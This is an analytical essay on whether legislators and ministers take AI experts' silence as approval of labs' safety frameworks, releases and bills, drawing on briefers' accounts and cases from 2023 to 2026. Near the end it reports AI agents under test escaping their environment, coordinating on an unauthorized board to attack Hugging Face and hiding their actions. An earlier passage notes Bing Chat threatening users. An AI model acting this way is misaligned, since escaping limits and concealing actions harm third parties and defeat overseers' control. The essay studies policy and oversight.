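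This doesn't show that the claim that policymakers read silence as approval is false, because most of the British evidence concerns ordinary parliamentarians, who have little to do with labs. lgonza and a co-author searched official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted 314 AI-related meetings with ministers at the UK's technology department, with about nine industry participants for every one from elsewhere. ControlAI had none of those meetings. Ministers and the civil servants who advise them are far more likely than ordinary parliamentarians to know what a safety framework is and who might object to it. The claim could still be true of the few dozen people who decide a country's AI policy, even if it is false of almost every legislator.

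Awareness has also grown since the first of these meetings. The head of CeSIA counts 40 sitting members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7% of Congress, but as more officials learn who the experts are, more will be able to notice their silence and misread it.

### Approval, insincerity or low risk?

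A few reports describe officials who did draw a conclusion, or might have. They don't all describe the same conclusion.

Only Leahy and Alfour come close to reporting that officials thought the community approved of AI labs. They had talked to investors and business peers as well as politicians, and they don't say which of these told them "many times" that they were a minority voice. Later in their essay, they list politicians among those confused "when it looks like the AI safety community is ok with scaling". However, the essay was mostly a complaint about praise for RSPs.

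The elected officials whom Soares mentioned in his exchange with Nanda seem to have inferred something else after noticing that lab staff talk about risk without asking the government to shut everyone down. Soares did not say how many officials there were, who they were or exactly what they said. He remarked in the same exchange that policy people readily dismiss warnings from labs on the grounds that the speakers clearly don't believe them and would act differently if they did. If these officials reasoned this way, they took the missing request as a sign that the warnings were insincere.

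People who brief policymakers often encounter the suspicion that AI's power is exaggerated. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology executives were overstating it to attract investors. The head of CeSIA heard "isn't it just hype?" in ministers' offices even after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. García Martínez answers such doubts by pointing to scientists with no financial stake and to lab employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly.

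An official who suspects hype is not approving of the lab, and she may think its framework is marketing too. But she is unlikely to hold a hearing on a danger she thinks the lab made up, so her scepticism helps the lab almost as much as her approval would.

Green-Lowe described a third possibility, that silence makes a risk look small. His example was the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The checks were meant to stop terrorists from ordering the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. His center was the only organization listed as endorsing the bill. He argued that when advocates don't endorse such bills, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the risk important and that it can save its political capital for other projects.

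This is the plainest account any briefer has given of how silence might mislead officials, but it concerns failing to support a bill rather than failing to object to a lab. Green-Lowe also cites no staffer who reasoned this way, and he was asking for money to keep endorsing bills. He may well be right, since an aide with a hundred other issues has good reason to skip a bill that only one group wants. But the aide could skip it because it looks unlikely to pass, without forming any opinion about the risk.

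His description of congressional offices suggests that this happens. He wrote that most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, so one of the questions staff asked him most often was what some other group thought of his policy. Staff who ask this are trying to find out who will oppose the bill rather than relying on silence, and they ask a lobbyist because it is quicker than looking it up.

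The three inferences call for different remedies. If an official thinks evaluators approve of a framework, one public criticism from an evaluator could correct her. If she thinks the risk is small, she needs experts to tell her how large they believe it is, and criticism of one framework may not do that. An official who suspects insincerity is harder to persuade, because she may doubt another warning from inside a lab for the same reason. She is more likely to believe someone who gives something up, for instance by resigning. People who urge experts to speak out tend to assume that officials have inferred approval, but reports of officials suspecting insincerity or hype are at least as common.

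### Do officials know why insiders stay quiet?

An official who does notice silence still has to guess whether an objector would have spoken, which depends partly on whistleblower protections. In a post quoted by García Martínez, Green-Lowe says that in December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were "very surprised" to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Some were the offices of Judiciary Committee members.

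If these offices had assumed that the law protected lab staff, they would have been too confident that anyone who saw something wrong would report it. In the earlier model, they would have set s, the chance that a disapprover stays silent, too low. But a staffer can be surprised by a fact without having relied on the opposite, and Green-Lowe doesn't report that the lack of complaints had reassured any office. Also, whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing to the authorities, and may not protect an employee who tells a podcast that her company's framework is weak.

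At least one senator on the committee had already considered the problem. In August 2024, three months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman asking for the company's agreements with its staff because he was concerned that they might deter employees from reporting problems to federal authorities. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people at AI companies from retaliation for reporting dangers or lawbreaking.

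Both the letter and the bill rest on the view that some insiders would speak if they could do so safely. Grassley therefore treated their silence as imposed, not as approval. He had particular reasons to do so, since he has championed whistleblowers for decades and the press had just published the evidence against OpenAI. His conduct shows that an official can discount silence once someone exposes its cause. It doesn't show how he would have interpreted silence from staff at a lab where no documents had leaked.

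### What officials say in public

Officials who speak publicly about AI risk mostly cite what experts have said. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who has co-chaired Parliament's cross-party AI group for nine years, drew on the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligence (Clement-Jones, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). He called the government's response inadequate but did not mention experts who had kept quiet. He declared an interest as a consultant on AI regulation to a law firm.

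He also told the House that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "admits that we understand only 3%" of how current systems work. Eight months earlier, García Martínez had recommended the same remark to campaigners as a memorable argument. He could have found it elsewhere, since Amodei made it on a podcast. But politicians need lines they can repeat, as she pointed out, and experts who stay silent don't give them any.

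A public statement can keep influencing policymakers after its signatories become less outspoken. ControlAI's main evidence in its meetings is a 2023 sentence, signed by leading scientists and the heads of several labs, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. García Martínez hands parliamentarians the list of signatories, and as they scan it they sometimes remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." In early 2026, the person who devised ControlAI's plan complained that the statement was nearly three years old and that the people involved had been less explicit since. Yet by May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 parliamentarians had backed a campaign text that opens with it. This suggests that these lawmakers weren't paying close attention to the signatories' later reticence, which should otherwise have troubled them.

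Their support isn't evidence that they know the subject well. A sceptical reader of ControlAI's claims picked five MPs at random from its list and searched for what they had said about AI. He found a speech about superintelligence by one of them, and for the other four either nothing or comments on subjects such as deepfakes and the effect of data centers on the climate.

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026, urging them to pause AI development and "stand by your words", according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). His letter quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up, and a similar promise Meta made in 2025. He called the race between the companies a betrayal of these commitments and concluded that the labs were acting in bad faith.

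Some officials worry about AI regardless of whether experts talk to them. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, said in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence was potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He cited experts who had testified to the House Science Committee that computers would exceed human intelligence in about 25 years. People who worked on AI risk had mostly ruled out political advocacy. Some were astonished to learn of the speech almost two decades later, after Sherman had held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing. Several of their organizations have contacted his office in recent years, long after the speech.

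### Asking the witnesses

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. Eli Crane, a Republican congressman from Arizona, asked the most direct question. According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Min's website, Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

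Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't deal with national security concerns. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that their constituents were relying on them, not on companies, for protection. No one quoted in the report answered yes.

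Every witness heard the question and could answer it immediately, so a member could fairly have presumed that nobody on the panel strongly believed the answer was yes. But whoever chose the witnesses largely decided what the panel would say. A member who took the panel's answers for the opinion of AI experts in general would have been misled by the selection of witnesses rather than by anyone's silence.

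Crane's question is weak evidence against the claim. He was worried and did not know what the experts thought, so he asked them. Other members were anxious too. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that in ten years "the house is on fire", and he blamed Congress, which he did not trust to set sensible limits. Nobody in the report suggests that the experts' silence had reassured the members. However, the members were discussing AI in general. They might have been less curious about a specific act, such as one company's framework, and might not have noticed if experts said nothing about it.

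The lack of officials who say, "The experts haven't objected, so I'm satisfied," is weak evidence against the claim, because the public record would look the same even if the claim were true. Officials who worry about AI give speeches and write letters, but an official who has concluded that the experts are content has nothing to announce and can drop the subject without leaving a trace.

### How reliable are the accounts?

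All the briefers relied on their own impressions of private conversations, and none published transcripts or a count of what officials said. García Martínez gives a figure of 80 to 85% but doesn't explain how she decided who was "only somewhat familiar" with AI. The European commenter's 88% is the remainder after subtracting two guesses.

Officials are also careful about what they say to visitors. García Martínez has learned not to read parliamentarians' silence as approval. She warns that they are too polite to tell a campaigner that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looks for concrete signs of interest, such as an offer to introduce her to a colleague. A Washington veteran who commented on Wasil's account was harsher, saying that many staffers get their jobs partly because they are good at pretending to listen.

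Selection could bias the accounts in either direction. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI and then wrote to others without an introduction. Those who agreed to see her may have been more curious than their colleagues. But parliamentarians who already knew the subject well had less need of a 45-minute briefing, and their absence would make parliamentarians as a group look more ignorant than they are.

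The briefers also stand to benefit from finding that officials have never heard the argument, since their job is to present it. Green-Lowe wrote that his center would have to close if it did not raise money within 30 days. The European commenter and the head of CeSIA both argued that the field needs many more people doing what they do. They would all have had some reason to overlook officials who knew the subject and were unimpressed.

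ControlAI's reports deserve more weight on whether parliamentarians think the safety community is happy with the labs, because they go against what its allies might have wanted to find. The organization has been close to Leahy and Alfour since its 2023 campaign against RSPs, and García Martínez borrows one of her stock phrases from a text the two men co-wrote. If parliamentarians had often told her that the safety community seemed happy with the labs, she would have had good reason to say so. Her first account lists poor experiences with chatbots, defeatism, trust in company boards and the idea that an AI must be conscious to scheme as obstacles, but it doesn't mention a belief that experts are content.

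That suggests British parliamentarians rarely, if ever, make the inference, or that they don't volunteer it. It is weak evidence about officials who work on AI full time, or about 2023, when RSPs were new, respected researchers were praising them, and Leahy and Alfour were having their meetings.

The people who briefed officials may be responsible for some of what officials didn't know. Wasil usually mentioned that people might lose control of AI as one of a longer list of dangers, without emphasizing it. He later came to think that sudden leaps in AI's abilities deserved more emphasis. The head of CeSIA describes a submission that about ten organizations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but the submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming one, because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading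 if it did. CeSIA declined to sign it. An official who read it could reasonably have guessed that the risks were not very serious.

No published survey appears to have asked legislators, aides or civil servants which AI experts they trust, or what they conclude when those experts say nothing. Briefers could collect some of this information at almost no expense. Before presenting, García Martínez could have asked each of her 140 audiences how they thought independent experts viewed the labs' safety policies, and written down the answers. She could then have distinguished officials who didn't know what experts thought from those who believed the experts seemed satisfied, and asked the second group why.

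## Have officials cited expert approval of labs' frameworks, releases and positions on bills?

Officials often say publicly why they welcome a lab's framework or reject a bill, and an official who was relying on experts' approval might well mention it. Four cases let us check whether officials did: the safety frameworks that labs published before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, California's SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

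At Bletchley, the British government quoted an expert's praise for its own guide, not for the labs' frameworks. We found no official in any of the four cases who cited the absence of objections.

### What experts said at Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, the UK Government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection published its policies later.

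On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. The first of its nine topics was "responsible capability scaling", the government's version of an RSP. The guide suggested that companies decide in advance how much risk they would accept, commit to particular safeguards at each level of risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. The government said it was not requiring any of this.

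Some of the best-known independent experts supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs). METR, then called ARC Evals, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) that widespread adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual. Christiano, who had helped design RSPs, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that most people he talked to were excited about them, though some had doubts about how they related to regulation.

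METR's staff knew that officials were discussing the idea, because a footnote to their page links to a speech by Donelan and a press release from a California state senator. Some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. On 26 October, the day before the companies' policies came out, METR edited the page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, "now or in the future". A footnote added that its staff held varying views on pauses.

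Researchers criticised the companies' actual policies within days. A team that included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh checked six companies against the 42 practices in the government's guide. He wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that none met them all and that Meta and Amazon got the lowest grades. No company had met the standards on preparing for worst-case scenarios or on letting outsiders examine its training data. He concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation".

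Soares read the policies on the eve of the summit and said that none was close to adequate. He thought nobody could responsibly scale the most advanced systems at that point under any policy. He ranked Anthropic's policy first and Meta's last, as the Cambridge reviewers had, although those reviewers judged only whether companies had done what the government asked. But he also called the government's request a fine step, though not the most important one, and thought it good that companies were starting to name conditions under which they would pause. An official who skimmed his review could have read it as either criticism or approval.

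*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a more technical objection. It compared Anthropic's RSP with the government's guidance and with the risks that other industries tolerate. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum tolerable rate in the literature ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The institute thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that. It also pointed out that the RSP mentioned communicating with governments only in one narrow case, involving a reckless competitor. Officials can use this kind of objection because it measures a lab against the government's own document and identifies something they would not be told.

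Experts were therefore not silent about the frameworks. The praise was mostly for the idea of RSPs, while much of the criticism was about the policies companies had written. Officials who heard only the praise could easily have overestimated experts' approval of the labs, even if they did not treat silence as approval.

### What officials said at Bletchley

The government's press release of 27 October quoted three people. Donelan welcomed the companies' decision to publish and said openness would increase public trust and so encourage people to use AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, called greater transparency "a first step towards providing assurance" that companies were acting responsibly. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT, said the government's guide moved the industry forward significantly and "sets a new bar for research and development".

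Smith's remark is a clear example of officials using outside approval, but he was speaking about the guide and did not assess any company's policy. The press release covered both, so a hurried reader might have assumed he approved of both.

Officials also relied on experts' authority, less obviously, in the guide itself. They wrote that it brought together "leading thinking in AI safety" from research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, and that they had worked with these groups throughout. An adviser who contributed and then said nothing in public would look like a supporter, even though helping to write a guide doesn't mean endorsing it, let alone the companies that claim to follow it. For people who seek influence through private advice, being mistaken for a supporter is a more realistic danger than officials keeping track of who hasn't spoken.

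Amodei presented Anthropic's RSP on 1 November, the first day of the summit (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Donelan chaired a roundtable that day on how labs should scale responsibly. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought companies were making "significant progress" on safety policies but needed to improve them within "months, not years". They called company policies "just the baseline" and said governments still needed to set standards and regulate. They noted "a continuing debate about how much we should aim to scale capabilities". Participants at another roundtable suggested that a pause in some aspects of development might be suitable in the near term.

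These summaries count against the claim in this case. Five days after welcoming the policies, Donelan, who had asked for them, chaired a discussion that found them insufficient and acknowledged disagreement about scaling. Its conclusion about regulation closely matches the caveat METR had just added, although there is no evidence that METR's edit influenced the participants. The government published the summaries as host of the summit, not as a statement of its own policy, so they are better evidence of what Donelan had heard than of what she believed.

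In *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), a written statement to Parliament on 9 November, Donelan said the government was "pleased" with the companies' response. By publishing, she said, they had formalized their positions "to enable public scrutiny". Christiano had wanted published policies for much the same reason, arguing that they would make policymakers and the public better able to debate whether the policies were adequate.

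By then the Cambridge team had already done some of that scrutiny and found that every company fell short. The team had published its criticism in plain language and judged the companies against the government's own standards, but Donelan's statement to Parliament did not mention its grades or anyone else's assessment of the companies. Perhaps she hadn't seen them, or saw no advantage in including criticism alongside good news. Campaigners who want experts to speak up should find this omission at least as troubling as the possibility that officials misread silence.

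Donelan was warmer in the House of Commons, where she said that publishing the policies ensured "transparency and a race to the top", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). In the same speech, she said she had long advocated responsible capability scaling and often called it "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers". When a Commons committee asked whether there would be an AI bill in the new session, she said no and pointed to the government's investment in AI safety, according to a transcript from the UK Parliament.

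The government set out its "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation in a white paper in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first RSP, so neither the praise for RSPs nor any silence about their faults can have caused that approach. Respected evaluators later praised RSPs, a minister took up the idea with enthusiasm, and her government then declined to legislate. The praise and any silence may have made the approach easier to maintain, since ministers could point to the policies when asked what the companies were doing about safety.

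### Did "responsible scaling" mislead officials?

Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, complained that the name "responsible scaling policies" would mislead policymakers. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he argued that "responsible scaling" implies that a lab will keep scaling and that not scaling isn't an option. Habryka objected that the name implies it is clearly possible to scale responsibly, which many people in the community doubted.

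Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers around him about ASL-3, the next class of model in Anthropic's RSP. They informally guessed that the yearly chance of such a system causing human extinction was well above 1%, with some guesses as high as 5%. He thought that if a 1% risk remained, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling". He proposed renaming RSPs "voluntary safety commitments" and adding a warning to each that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

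He also predicted that labs would push a weak RSP and that policymakers would accept it, because it seemed to offer safety without sacrificing any progress. A weak RSP and an ambitious one can look alike, because the difference lies in technical details and the policies don't put numbers on the remaining risk. On this account, officials are misled by an attractive name and their own lack of expertise, and experts' statements or silence matter only if they help officials tell the two versions apart.

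One commenter found the post frustrating because it mostly discussed whether existing RSPs were good enough, when hardly anyone claimed they were. He thought the important question was whether turning RSPs into law would make better laws easier or harder to pass later, and he thought it would make them easier to pass.

The official record partly supports each of them. Donelan's smoke alarm comparison fits Campos's worry, because an alarm only detects a problem, while a serious RSP also commits a company to stop. But her department's guide did ask companies to prepare to pause, let outsiders verify their compliance and tell the government when a model crossed a risk threshold. Civil servants in her department understood what a demanding version would contain, even if they didn't require one.

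The state senator in METR's footnote, San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, is a better counterexample. Hearing about responsible scaling did not persuade him that the labs could be left to manage it themselves. The following year he introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols.

### Experts and officials on SB 1047

Few AI bills have drawn so many experts into public argument. In August 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation. More than a hundred current and former lab employees backed it in September. LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, publicly opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it.

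In a July letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes and do less to enforce precautions before any harm had happened. Wiener then amended the bill and said he had addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. In Anthropic's second letter, sent in August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

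Wiener's remark shows that officials do cite objections when they have a reason to. He needed to show that he had listened to industry, and Anthropic had told him in writing what it wanted. He could not have cited someone who disliked the bill but said nothing.

The bill's main opponents in elected office appealed to scientific evidence instead. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to reject the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their letter, in which they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause "mass casualties or harmful weapons created". In his veto message, which the paper also quotes, Newsom wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and that he wanted ways of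 managing risk that were "rooted in science and fact".

Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from such quotations out of context, and Newsom's message contained more than the quoted words. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also complained that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence while smaller models did harm.

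Neither quotation cites experts' approval or silence. Lofgren and her colleagues relied instead on a lack of evidence that advanced models had caused such harm, and concluded that the danger was not well enough established to justify the bill. That conclusion resembles the one Green-Lowe feared officials would draw when nobody endorses a bill, which is that the risk is small.

This has the same weakness as reading silence as approval, since systems that haven't been built yet can't have caused any casualties, however dangerous they may be. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that this record helped engineers disregard safety warnings.

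They also argue that companies partly control which evidence exists. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which dismayed many researchers. When companies withhold such lessons, officials looking for evidence find less of it. If an official then decides that the danger is unproven, a lab's silence has misled her, and she may never have considered whether the safety community was silent too.

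After the veto, seventeen authors published a call for AI policy based on science and evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of them, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. An official who took the article as the view of independent academics would have been mistaken.

When Newsom announced the veto, he named Li, who had spoken against the bill, among the experts who would help California develop safeguards for AI. He may have valued her expertise more than her opposition, but he did not have to guess what she thought of the bill.

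We can't learn from SB 1047 how officials interpret silence, because famous experts took both sides. Anyone who followed the fight knew that experts disagreed, and would hardly have noticed one more silent researcher. The case does show that vocal support from eminent experts may not be enough. Hinton, Bengio and Russell said exactly what campaigners want experts to say, in a letter to the people who would decide. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

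### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its RSP, which no longer included the promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Supporters of RSPs had valued that promise. METR's 2023 page listed readiness to pause as one of five key parts of a good policy. Christiano had written that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, partly because it made a pause more likely if protective measures fell behind.

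The change therefore removed one of the reasons experts had given for their praise. An official who remembered the praise and heard nobody withdraw it might assume it still applied. Silence seems more likely to mislead officials in this way than in the way the original claim describes, because the official would be relying on a real statement and would only have to overlook that the policy had since changed.

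Critics had warned about this weakness from the start. METR's page said that a lab might sometimes continue scaling even though it was unsafe, if its rivals were more dangerous still and it had exhausted other remedies. The lab would have to inform its employees, board and state authorities. Campos called this a "white knight clause that kills commitments", because no company thinks of itself as the villain. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it. He also doubted the assurance that labs would start with modest policies and make them stricter, and asked for an example of an industry that had done so within five years. Less than two and a half years later, Anthropic removed the best-known commitment in its policy.

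Experts objected to the removal, including the panel that graded the labs five months later, in July. Journalists covered the panel's report, so an official who followed AI could easily have seen the criticism.

At least one elected official, Sanders, noticed that the promise was gone. As Axios describes his August letter, he relied on the labs' own promises. An official can check whether a company has kept a written promise without an evaluator's help. Sanders was also not typical, since he already wanted development to stop.

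In May 2024, the UK and South Korea persuaded 16 companies, including Anthropic, to sign a set of safety commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* says that, in the extreme, the companies would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". A British or Korean official could have asked Anthropic how its new RSP fitted with that commitment. If none did, experts' silence doesn't explain it well, because the officials' own predecessors had negotiated the text.

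### OpenAI releases Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cyber risk under its own safety framework. When OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, officials already knew from that rating that it might be dangerous. They still needed to know whether the safeguards were good enough, which is much harder for outsiders to judge because an expert would want to test the model with and without its safeguards, and few people have that access.

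This makes silence about Astra especially uninformative. Suppose that 70% of experts have no basis for an opinion on the safeguards, and the rest are evenly divided. Suppose also that experts are fairly candid, so only 30% of those who disapprove stay quiet, along with everyone else. An expert who says nothing then has about a 17% chance of approving. An official who took her silence as approval would usually be wrong, even if nobody had intimidated her or threatened to cut off her access.

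Experts could also object to different decisions about Astra. One might accept OpenAI's safeguards but think no company should build such a model. Another might welcome the model as a tool for defenders and object only to who may use it. An official who took an expert's silence as approval would have to ask which of these decisions the expert approved of.

No official statement found for this report cites experts' reactions to the release or the lack of them. The case doesn't yet support either side, because the release is only about a month old and officials may not have had occasion to explain what they relied on.

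### Why officials would rarely write it down

The search for these cases found no one citing experts' failure to object. Officials cited praise for a government guide, a debate about scaling, a shortage of evidence, a lab's requests and a lab's broken promise. The search was small and weighted heavily towards one British department in autumn 2023. It covered the British government's Bletchley documents, Donelan's statements to Parliament, the quoted passages from the Lofgren letter and Newsom's veto message, and press coverage of Sanders's letter.

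If officials do read silence as approval, such documents would still seldom show it. A press officer can quote an expert who approves, as the British government quoted Smith, but cannot quote experts who say nothing. It would also be rash for a minister to announce that no expert had objected to a lab's framework, because any expert who had could contradict her. She could instead welcome the framework for its transparency without mentioning her impression of the experts' views, which she might not even be aware of having formed.

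Legislative staff record silence when a procedure lets them verify it. The California analysts who noted that they had received no timely opposition to a privacy bill could check the letters on file. Nobody keeps such a file for safety frameworks or model releases, so officials have no routine occasion to record that there were no objections.

The missing citations are only weak evidence against the claim that officials read silence as approval, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the claim is true, but only one document in 20 would say so. The chance of finding no such remark in six documents would then be 0.95^6, or about 74%. Someone who had thought the claim as likely as not would lower its probability only to 42%. Even that is too large a change, because several of the British documents came from the same department within two weeks and aren't independent of one another.

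Private records would be a better place to look. Donelan's civil servants presumably gave her a briefing on the companies' policies before she addressed Parliament in November 2023. It might show whether they told her about the Cambridge grades, assured her that independent experts were broadly content, or didn't mention the experts. Researchers could request it under Britain's freedom of information law, although the government may withhold papers on how it forms policy. They couldn't request the records behind Lofgren's letter this way, because the American Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so they would have to ask the aides who drafted it.

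## What happened when lab staff and experts spoke in 2026?

In September 2026 several lab employees said in public roughly what Soares had wanted them to say a year earlier, and dozens of members of Congress reacted within days. Their reaction helps test the claim that officials read silence as approval. If an official reasons consistently, her current estimate of the danger from AI equals the average of the estimates she might reach after listening for insiders, weighted by how likely each is. So if hearing from insiders raises her estimate, listening for them and hearing nothing must have lowered it. The test is rough because Congress may also have been reacting to an attack on a company by AI agents that summer, the heavy press coverage of it, and an election eight weeks away.

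### From the Hugging Face attack to the September letters

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

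Lab employees then published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. A copy of the signatory list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Nanda signed under their own names, but 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

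On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published an independent review of the OpenAI agents. According to MeriTalk's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents also looked for ways to hide what they had done.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his equity in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone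 within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. On 15 September, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for legislation. The next day, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter asking for binding federal standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it in full.

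Coxon and Hubinger had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so neither was silent before September. By then they had become much blunter, and Coxon had given up a job and a good deal of money. The episode is therefore more a comparison of mild and stark public statements than of silence and speech. The four-step claim is also about objections to a single framework, release or position on a bill, whereas Coxon accused two companies of racing recklessly.

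### Lawmakers' reactions before Amodei's essay

Some members of Congress had been campaigning on AI for months and treated Coxon's posts as further proof of their case. Sanders said that even AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who was working with him on a ban on superintelligence, wrote, "This is an emergency." In International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, Lieu called the posts "exhibit number 739" for his kill switch bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that Congress was still "on the sidelines" when it should have acted long ago.

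Others were less known for speaking on the subject. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, posted that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told Axios, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Moran agreed that Congress couldn't ignore AI but added that "we need AI to flourish".

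In *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it drew in lawmakers "who do not often forcefully engage" in debates over governing AI. Reuters gave no count and didn't say which earlier statements it meant. Democrats made most of the calls for new rules, though some Republicans joined them.

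The reaction to Coxon's posts is evidence against one of Nanda's arguments. Nanda had expected hardly anyone to notice if lab staff spoke, partly because most of them have no public profile. Coxon wasn't famous, but his posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours. The reaction fits Nanda's other point fairly well, that officials can't tell which employees do safety work. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a lab builds a model's basic abilities, and this didn't seem to matter to the lawmakers who cited him.

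At least one senior Democrat was not persuaded by Coxon's warning. The lawmaker, the party's most senior member on a congressional committee, told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Many experts say they hold back because they fear this reaction. But the same lawmaker said Congress needed "a better handle" on AI and supported a special committee to study it, so the warning may have reduced Coxon's credibility without making the lawmaker less willing to act.

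### Did anyone mention the earlier silence?

None of the members quoted in these reports in September said they were surprised by what the insiders thought, as a lawmaker who had taken the insiders' silence as approval might have. None mentioned that lab staff had previously been quiet, either. Journalists quoted only some of the many statements made that week, so someone may well have said so elsewhere.

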